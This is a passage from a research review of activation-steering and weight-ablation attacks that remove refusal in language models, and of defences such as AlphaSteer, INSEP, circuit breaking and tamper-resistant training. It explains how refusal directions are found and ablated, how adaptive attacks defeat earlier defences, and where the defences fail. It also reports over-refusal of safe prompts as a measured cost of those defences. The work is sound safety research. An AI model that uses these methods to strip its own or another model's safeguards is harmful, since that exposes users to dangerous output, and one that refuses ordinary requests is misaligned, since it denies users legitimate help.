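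The fluency check identifies Model B without any benign prompts, but it cannot distinguish A from C because their results on harmful prompts are identical. Only the benign prompts show that C writes worse answers to ordinary requests and refuses many safe ones.

In Model C, the same steering removes some refusals and causes others. Dang and Ngo found that some directions in Llama-3.1-8B push activations one way on harmful prompts and the opposite way on benign ones, which could explain this. Steering along such a direction could make a model refuse prompts that sound dangerous while it still answers most ordinary requests.

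Of the three models, only Model A's results support the claim that steering removed refusal selectively. A tester who used only XSTest would choose Model B, which refuses the fewest safe prompts, while one who used only MMLU would see no meaningful difference between the three models.

### Showing that a defence works

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. A tester who claims that a defence works therefore has to show that the defended model still answers benign prompts. The tester should send these prompts with the defence on and no attack running, since that is how an ordinary user would use the model.

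The *HarmBench* paper trained a model called R2D2 against automated attacks and reported that it kept high performance on benign tasks. On a test of conversation, it scored above one comparable model and close to another. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) then found that earlier evaluations of such models had used the chat template when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness. R2D2 often refused ordinary requests when the template was used.

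Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the attacker's side. Averaged over their three judges, R2D2's harmfulness score under their standard attack was about 45%, the second lowest of the 12 hardened models and well below the overall average of 70%. By that measure R2D2 looked like one of the strongest defences, but it also gave the least helpful answers to benign prompts of any model in the group.

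Across the 12 models, those that gave more helpful answers to benign prompts also tended to give more helpful answers to harmful ones when steered. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model that cannot follow benign prompts well can hardly follow harmful ones, even when it does not refuse.

The correlation is weaker evidence than the R2D2 case. It is based on 12 models, several of which share a base model or a method of defence. The same judge also scored both kinds of answer, so any bias toward a model's style would have raised both of its scores.

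I also doubt that lost ability is the main reason for R2D2's low score. When Chen and colleagues adapted the attack to R2D2, the best combination of changes raised its average score to about 81%. A model that had lost the ability to write such answers could not have reached that score. More likely, R2D2 tended to refuse in general, which gave the standard attack misleading examples of faithful answers.

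If a defended model scores low on harmful prompts and also answers benign ones badly, the low score is not yet evidence of a good defence. Under either explanation, the tester should compare the model with its undefended version on the same benign prompts, and adapt the attack before concluding that it fails.

Good answers to benign prompts are not enough either, because they don't show whether the defence withstands stronger attacks. A defence needs both results, and they should come from the same version of the model with the same settings. Otherwise a developer could report safety at a strict setting and usefulness at a lenient one, although no user could have both at once.

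### What a report should measure

The table lists the measurements I would expect in a report on a steering attack or a defence against one.

| Measurement | What it rules out | Claims that need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful prompts without steering, with the same number of tries | Harmful answers that the model would have given anyway | All |
| Share of answers that collapsed, and attack success among all prompts with collapsed answers counted as failures | Gibberish that passes for a successful attack | All |
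| A second judge that the attack did not use, and human labels for a sample of answers | Results that depend on one judge's errors | All |
| A random direction at the same steering strength | An effect that any equally large push would have | Selective removal |
| Free-form benign answers, compared in pairs with the original model's | Damage that multiple-choice tests miss | Selective removal, working defence |
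| Full and partial refusals of safe prompts that sound harmful | Refusals that have moved to benign prompts, or a defence that refuses too much | Selective removal, working defence |
| An attack adapted to the defended model | Apparent robustness that comes from a badly fitted attack | Working defence |

Each rate should be reported with the number of prompts used to measure it. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 prompts are enough to estimate an average score to within about 5 points with 90% confidence, even in the worst case. With 100 prompts, the same calculation gives a margin of about 8 points, so a test of that size could easily miss a modest loss in benign quality.

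## How do defences use benign prompts, and do they hold?

Defences against harmful answers use benign prompts mainly to limit side effects, because a developer who trains or steers a model to refuse harmful prompts also needs examples of behaviour that should stay the same. One recent defence, INSEP, also uses benign prompts to hide the refusal direction from attackers. Many older defences failed when researchers tried stronger attacks, and INSEP's developers have not tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

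### Training a model to keep refusing

Circuit breaking makes a model answer harmful prompts with incoherent text. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to refuse despite the perturbation. Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) perturbs them by removing a refusal direction. According to Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, this direction comes from average activations, so the defender needs benign prompts to find it, just as an attacker does.

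According to *TamperBench* (2026), each round of tamper-resistant training (TAR) simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data for several steps. The developer then adjusts the original model so that it would still be safe after that attack.

A model could meet the aim of all these methods by refusing every prompt or giving garbled answers, so training must also preserve its answers to benign prompts. INSEP does this by penalising the model for drifting from its original answers to those prompts. When Brugere and colleagues removed the penalty on Qwen2.5-7B, average harmfulness under attack fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, but over-refusal rose from 7% to 29% and the share of coherent answers fell from 100% to 59%. The damage varied widely across three training runs.

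### Results on 12 hardened models

Chen and colleagues compared their steering attack with five earlier ones on 12 hardened models. The table averages the harmfulness scores from their three judges. Where a row covers several models, it gives the lowest and highest averages.

| Defence | Models | Best earlier steering attack | Chen and colleagues' attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breaking | 2 | 2–34% | 81–83% |
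| Representation bending, which also alters activations | 2 | 27–74% | 69–85% |
| Unlearning of harmful knowledge | 2 | 2–9% | 60–74% |
| Training refusal beyond the first few tokens | 3 | 2–63% | 76–77% |
| Latent adversarial training | 1 | 29% | 84% |
| R2D2 | 1 | 37% | 45% |
| Tamper-resistant training | 1 | 29% | 35% |

The overall average was about 70%. The attack supplied no example answers, so the harmful knowledge it recovered must still have been in the unlearned models.

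TAR held up best. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because TAR trains against changes to all of a model's parameters, while steering amounts to changing only some of them. Latent adversarial training did much worse on another version of Llama-3, even though it trains against changes to activations, the same thing steering edits. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on one model per method. Damage to the model can also lower the score, as it partly did for R2D2. Brugere and colleagues did not include TAR in their broader comparison.

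### Why earlier tests were too weak

The developers of circuit breaking reported that perturbing activations could not bypass it, based on tests with the steering method from *Representation Engineering*. When Chen and colleagues ran that method on all 12 hardened models, its success rate averaged 2% and never exceeded 4%. Because the method failed against every model, its failure against circuit breaking is not evidence that circuit breaking is especially robust.

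Arditi and colleagues' procedure found no usable direction in three of the 12 models, but Chen and colleagues' attack scored between 74% and 83% on those three.

Earlier defences against abliteration, which permanently removes a refusal direction from a model's weights, were also tested too narrowly. Brugere and colleagues found that developers had tested each defence against at most one abliteration attack and on no more than five models. The developers had also relied mostly on measures that count evasive or incoherent answers as safe.

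### Steering that spares benign activations

Steering can also serve as a defence, but pushing every activation towards refusal makes the model refuse benign prompts too. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, instead calculate a separate push for each activation:

h′ = h + αMh

Here h is the activation, α is the steering strength, and M is a matrix that the defender computes from examples. If the columns of H_b are benign activations and the columns of H_m are harmful ones, M should satisfy

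MH_b = 0 and MH_m ≈ R

where every column of R is the same refusal vector r. The first condition gives benign activations no push at all, and the second pushes harmful ones by about r.

To meet the first condition, AlphaSteer looks for directions in which the benign activations have no component. These are the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ whose eigenvalues are zero, and together they span what mathematicians call the null space. If the columns of U are these eigenvectors, then

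P = UUᵀ

keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and deletes the rest, so PH_b = 0. AlphaSteer sets M = NP, which guarantees MH_b = NPH_b = 0 whatever N is. It then chooses N by least squares, with a penalty on large values, so that NPH_m comes close to R.

In this invented example, each activation has three numbers. The third is zero in every benign training prompt, so P keeps only that number. The harmful training prompt is (3, 1, 4) and r is (0, 2, 2), so the push is r multiplied by a quarter of the third number (ignoring the penalty).

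| Prompt | Activation | Push when α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, from the training set | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmful, from the training set | (3, 1, 4) | (0, 2, 2) |
| Benign, of an unfamiliar kind | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Harmful, with a new jailbreak | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The last two rows show how the method can fail. A benign prompt unlike those in the training set may be pushed towards refusal. If a jailbreak moves a harmful prompt's activation into the space that benign prompts occupy, the method doesn't push it towards refusal, because the rule that exempts benign prompts then applies to it too.

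Real benign activations usually have at least a small component in every direction, so AlphaSteer treats a chosen share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. Its steering therefore shifts benign activations slightly. A larger share gives AlphaSteer more directions to use on harmful prompts but protects benign ones less.

Sheng and colleagues tested the method on seven text jailbreaks:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
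| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks blocked, no defence | 48% | 21% | 25% |
| Attacks blocked, AlphaSteer | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered, no defence | 92% | 97% | 82% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered, AlphaSteer | 91% | 96% | 79% |

Adding r to every activation blocked all the attacks on Llama, but the model then answered only 4% of the safe prompts. Another method steers only when an activation resembles those of known malicious prompts. With that method, all three models scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems, probably because it misclassified the problems as malicious.

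If a defence depends on recognising harmful prompts, steering may add little beyond that recognition. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a detector on harmful prompts and on benign prompts that sounded harmful, then steered the model towards refusal whenever the detector fired. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, this cut the success rate of one text attack from 98% to 5%, but it worked no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired. AlphaSteer's main results do not include this comparison.

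None of these tests involved an attacker who edits activations. AlphaSteer runs alongside the model, so someone running an open model could leave it out. It can still protect a hosted chatbot from its users.

### Training on simulated jailbreaks

Tests show this weakness to new jailbreaks. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained AlphaSteer on Mistral-7B with three kinds of jailbreak and tested it on three others. The model's average harmfulness score on those other three was about 30%, roughly half the undefended level. When AlphaSteer was trained on all six kinds, the score on the same three was about 7%.

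A defence published in May 2026 needs no examples of jailbreaks. It starts with the activations of harmful prompts that the model refuses and moves them along learned directions that have large, consistent effects on later layers. Many of the resulting activations make the model comply. On Llama-3-8B, an average of 62 out of 128 directions per prompt had this effect. The new activations lie beyond those in the original training set, so they can stand in for jailbreaks that nobody has collected.

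The defence then learns a function f that assigns a height to every activation, with refusals at the top. At each step it moves an activation a little way uphill:

h′ = h + η∇f(h)

where η is the step size and ∇f(h) is the slope at h. Training makes the slope steep around simulated jailbreaks and penalises the average of |∇f(h)|² over benign activations. Benign prompts should therefore sit on nearly flat ground, where steering barely moves them. Training alternates between finding simulated jailbreaks that the current slopes handle badly and reshaping f to handle them.

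Across six kinds of text jailbreak, average harmfulness fell from 15% to 4% on Llama-3-8B, from 60% to 5% on Mistral-7B, and from 33% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B. Circuit breaking scored between 4% and 6% on the same models, so the main difference was in over-refusal. The table shows how often each defended model refused safe questions that sound harmful, taken from a test called OR-Bench:

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
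| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Circuit breaking | 49.0% | 83.3% | 35.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 38.4% | 32.3% | 28.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.5% |
| *Steering Beyond the Support* | 16.6% | 20.7% | 23.3% |

The new defence refused fewer safe questions than the others, but still two to twelve times as many as the undefended models. Its training data included 500 questions from OR-Bench, which may have helped it on this test. AlphaSteer did much worse here than on XSTest, where it added at most three points of over-refusal. A defence can therefore barely affect how a model answers familiar benign prompts and still make it refuse benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

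*Steering Beyond the Support* also includes a small adaptive test on Mistral-7B, using an attack that optimises a prompt suffix. The attack scored 63% without the defence and 7% with it. The score rose to 13% when the attacker optimised the suffix against the defended model, and to 16% when the attacker also looked for activations where the slope was flat. Both scores are still well below 63%, but this attacker could change only the text.

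### Making harmful and benign activations overlap

Most training defences leave the difference between harmful and benign activations in place, so an attacker can measure it again on the defended model. INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues introduced in November 2026, tries to remove the difference along the direction that the attacker would estimate. For a chosen layer, let r̂ be the difference in means, scaled to length 1, and let p = h·r̂ be an activation's position along it. The separability ratio is

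d = (average p on harmful prompts − average p on benign prompts)² / (variance of p on harmful prompts + variance of p on benign prompts)

Suppose the harmful average is 5, the benign average is 1, and both variances are 1. The ratio is then 4²/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3.1 and 2.9 and leaves the variances unchanged, the ratio falls to 0.2²/2 = 0.02. Shrinking all the activations would not lower the ratio, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor.

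At each training step, INSEP selects the harmful and benign prompts that are easiest to tell apart, recalculates r̂ from them, and adjusts the model to lower the ratio. Three other terms train the model to reproduce its original refusals of harmful prompts, to reproduce its original answers to benign ones, and to refuse harmful prompts even when its reply has been started with words of agreement. Benign prompts thus provide both the activations that harmful ones should resemble and the answers that should stay the same.

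The choice of benign prompts seems to have mattered little. On Llama-3.2-1B, Brugere and colleagues combined the same large set of harmful prompts with either ordinary Alpaca instructions or benign prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The overall score, averaged over two ways of selecting examples, was 0.667 in both cases. This was an early test on one small model, but it provides no evidence that a defender needs closely matched benign prompts.

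### Seven defences, five attacks and eight models

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Besides circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and ReFAT, they included:

- ART, which also trains refusal to survive the removal of an estimated direction
- AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal inside the model
- Booster, which developers designed to resist harmful fine-tuning

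Four of the five attacks edit the weights: ablation of the difference in means, Marshall and colleagues' affine edit, removal of several local directions, and an automated search for the best ablation. The fifth, prefilling, starts the model's reply with words of agreement. The researchers trained each defence three times and repeated three of the attacks with three random seeds.

They also measured coherence, over-refusal, MMLU accuracy and directness, the share of replies that really try to answer the question. A composite score combines these with harm:

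composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU accuracy / original MMLU accuracy)

The middle term uses only the worst of the three behaviours, so coherent refusals do not offset constant refusing. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP had an average harm of 0.075, an over-refusal rate of 0.064 and no loss on MMLU, giving a score of 0.925 × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.87.

These are the averages across models:

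| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average over attacks | Composite, worst attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INSEP | 8.3% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 16.2% | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Latent adversarial training | 22.5% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Circuit breaking | 30.8% | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| ART | 35.2% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Booster | 37.7% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| None | 49.9% | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| ReFAT | 58.6% | 0.39 | 0.23 |

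INSEP had the highest average composite score on every model. It also led on every model except Mistral-7B when only the worst attack counted. Other defences sometimes had lower harm, but only by damaging the model. For example, latent adversarial training cut harm to 0.3% on Llama-3.2-1B but made the model refuse 87% of benign prompts. INSEP also had side effects, making Phi-4 refuse about 22% of the benign test prompts.

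The low rankings of older defences may partly reflect how the researchers trained them, since different versions of a defence can evidently behave very differently. In this comparison, circuit breaking barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harm under ablation, which was 79.7% with the defence and 80.1% without it. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, however, circuit breaking cut the same model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 96% to 17%, while *Steering Beyond the Support* reports a fall from 90% to 85%.

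Brugere and colleagues therefore also searched for better settings for five of the defences on Qwen2.5-7B. The best version of circuit breaking held harm to about 3% or less under four attacks, but harm still reached 82% under ablation. The top-scoring version of INSEP allowed 31% harm under ablation, compared with 5% at the default settings. The search had scored versions on only two of the attacks, so a defence tuned against a few attacks can still be vulnerable to others.

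### Does INSEP hide refusal or only one direction?

On Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP reduced the AUC for separating harmful from benign prompts along their difference in means from 0.997 to 0.488, which is about chance. But linear discriminant analysis (LDA) still separated them with an AUC of 0.999, so the defended model still represents the distinction.

When Brugere and colleagues ablated the LDA direction, harm reached 40% on the undefended model but only 4% with INSEP. This fits Dang and Ngo's finding that the LDA direction controls refusal poorly. When the attacker computed the difference in means from a different set of prompts, harm reached 49% on the undefended model and 3% with INSEP.

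INSEP was less effective against other attacks. It lowers separability only at the last token of the prompt, and an attacker who also searched earlier tokens raised worst-case harm to 33%. Training INSEP on five token positions reduced this to 13%, compared with 80% for the undefended model. On average, the most damaging of the five main attacks removes several local directions, which INSEP's training does not target.

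### Varying the wording of refusals

Labunets proposed a simpler way to make refusal harder to remove in August 2026. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the refusal direction to the repetitive way in which models learn to refuse. During training, a refusal that begins with token t produces this gradient at the last layer:

g = −w_t + Σ p_k w_k

where w_k is the vector that the model uses to score token k, and p_k is the probability it gives that token. If every refusal begins with "I", every gradient contains the same term, −w_I. Training then pushes the activations of many different harmful prompts in a similar direction, which an attacker can find and remove.

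Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank of a matrix, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It equals 1 when all the rows lie along one line, and rises as they spread evenly over more directions. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, it is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common token. If half of all refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 2 no matter how varied the rest are. If ten first tokens are equally common, it is 10.

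The experiments used one model, OLMo-2-1B. Labunets subtracted the average benign activation from the activations of 60 harmful prompts, and the resulting differences had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. The shifts that a training step on refusals would cause had a similar stable rank and pointed along much the same axis as the refusal direction. Across released versions of the model, ablation had little effect before safety tuning, when the model rarely refused, but worked after the first stage of fine-tuning.

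Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, varying whether the refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. He compared the models once each refused about 60% of the questions. When the first tokens were more varied, the stable rank was higher and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals.

This supports the explanation, but it is a limited test of a defence. The experiment trained the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, so it could not test whether a model with varied refusals would still answer benign prompts. Labunets did not test attacks that remove several directions, the obvious response to a more spread-out refusal signal, and doubts that varied wording would be a complete defence.

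### Adaptive attackers and larger models

Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. Chen and colleagues' attack would be an especially useful test because it learns from judged answers and does not depend only on the first contrast between harmful and benign prompts. INSEP removes the difference in means between the two groups, but a linear probe could still separate them. If some direction still controls refusal, the attack might find it. If the attack failed even when adapted to INSEP, that would be much stronger evidence that the defence holds than the present results.

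Resistance to steering would not make an open model safe from harmful fine-tuning. After 100 steps of such fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 72% with INSEP and 73% without a defence. With each of the other six defences, its score was within seven points of the undefended model's.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. INSEP was tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the refusal-wording study used one with 1 billion, and Sheng and colleagues say it is unknown how well AlphaSteer works on larger models and on reasoning models. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that combining steering with text attacks tended to change attack success more in larger Qwen models, even though they were safer to begin with. The trend was not smooth, and the audit tested only undefended models, so its results don't show whether a defence that works at 14 billion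 parameters would work in a much larger model.
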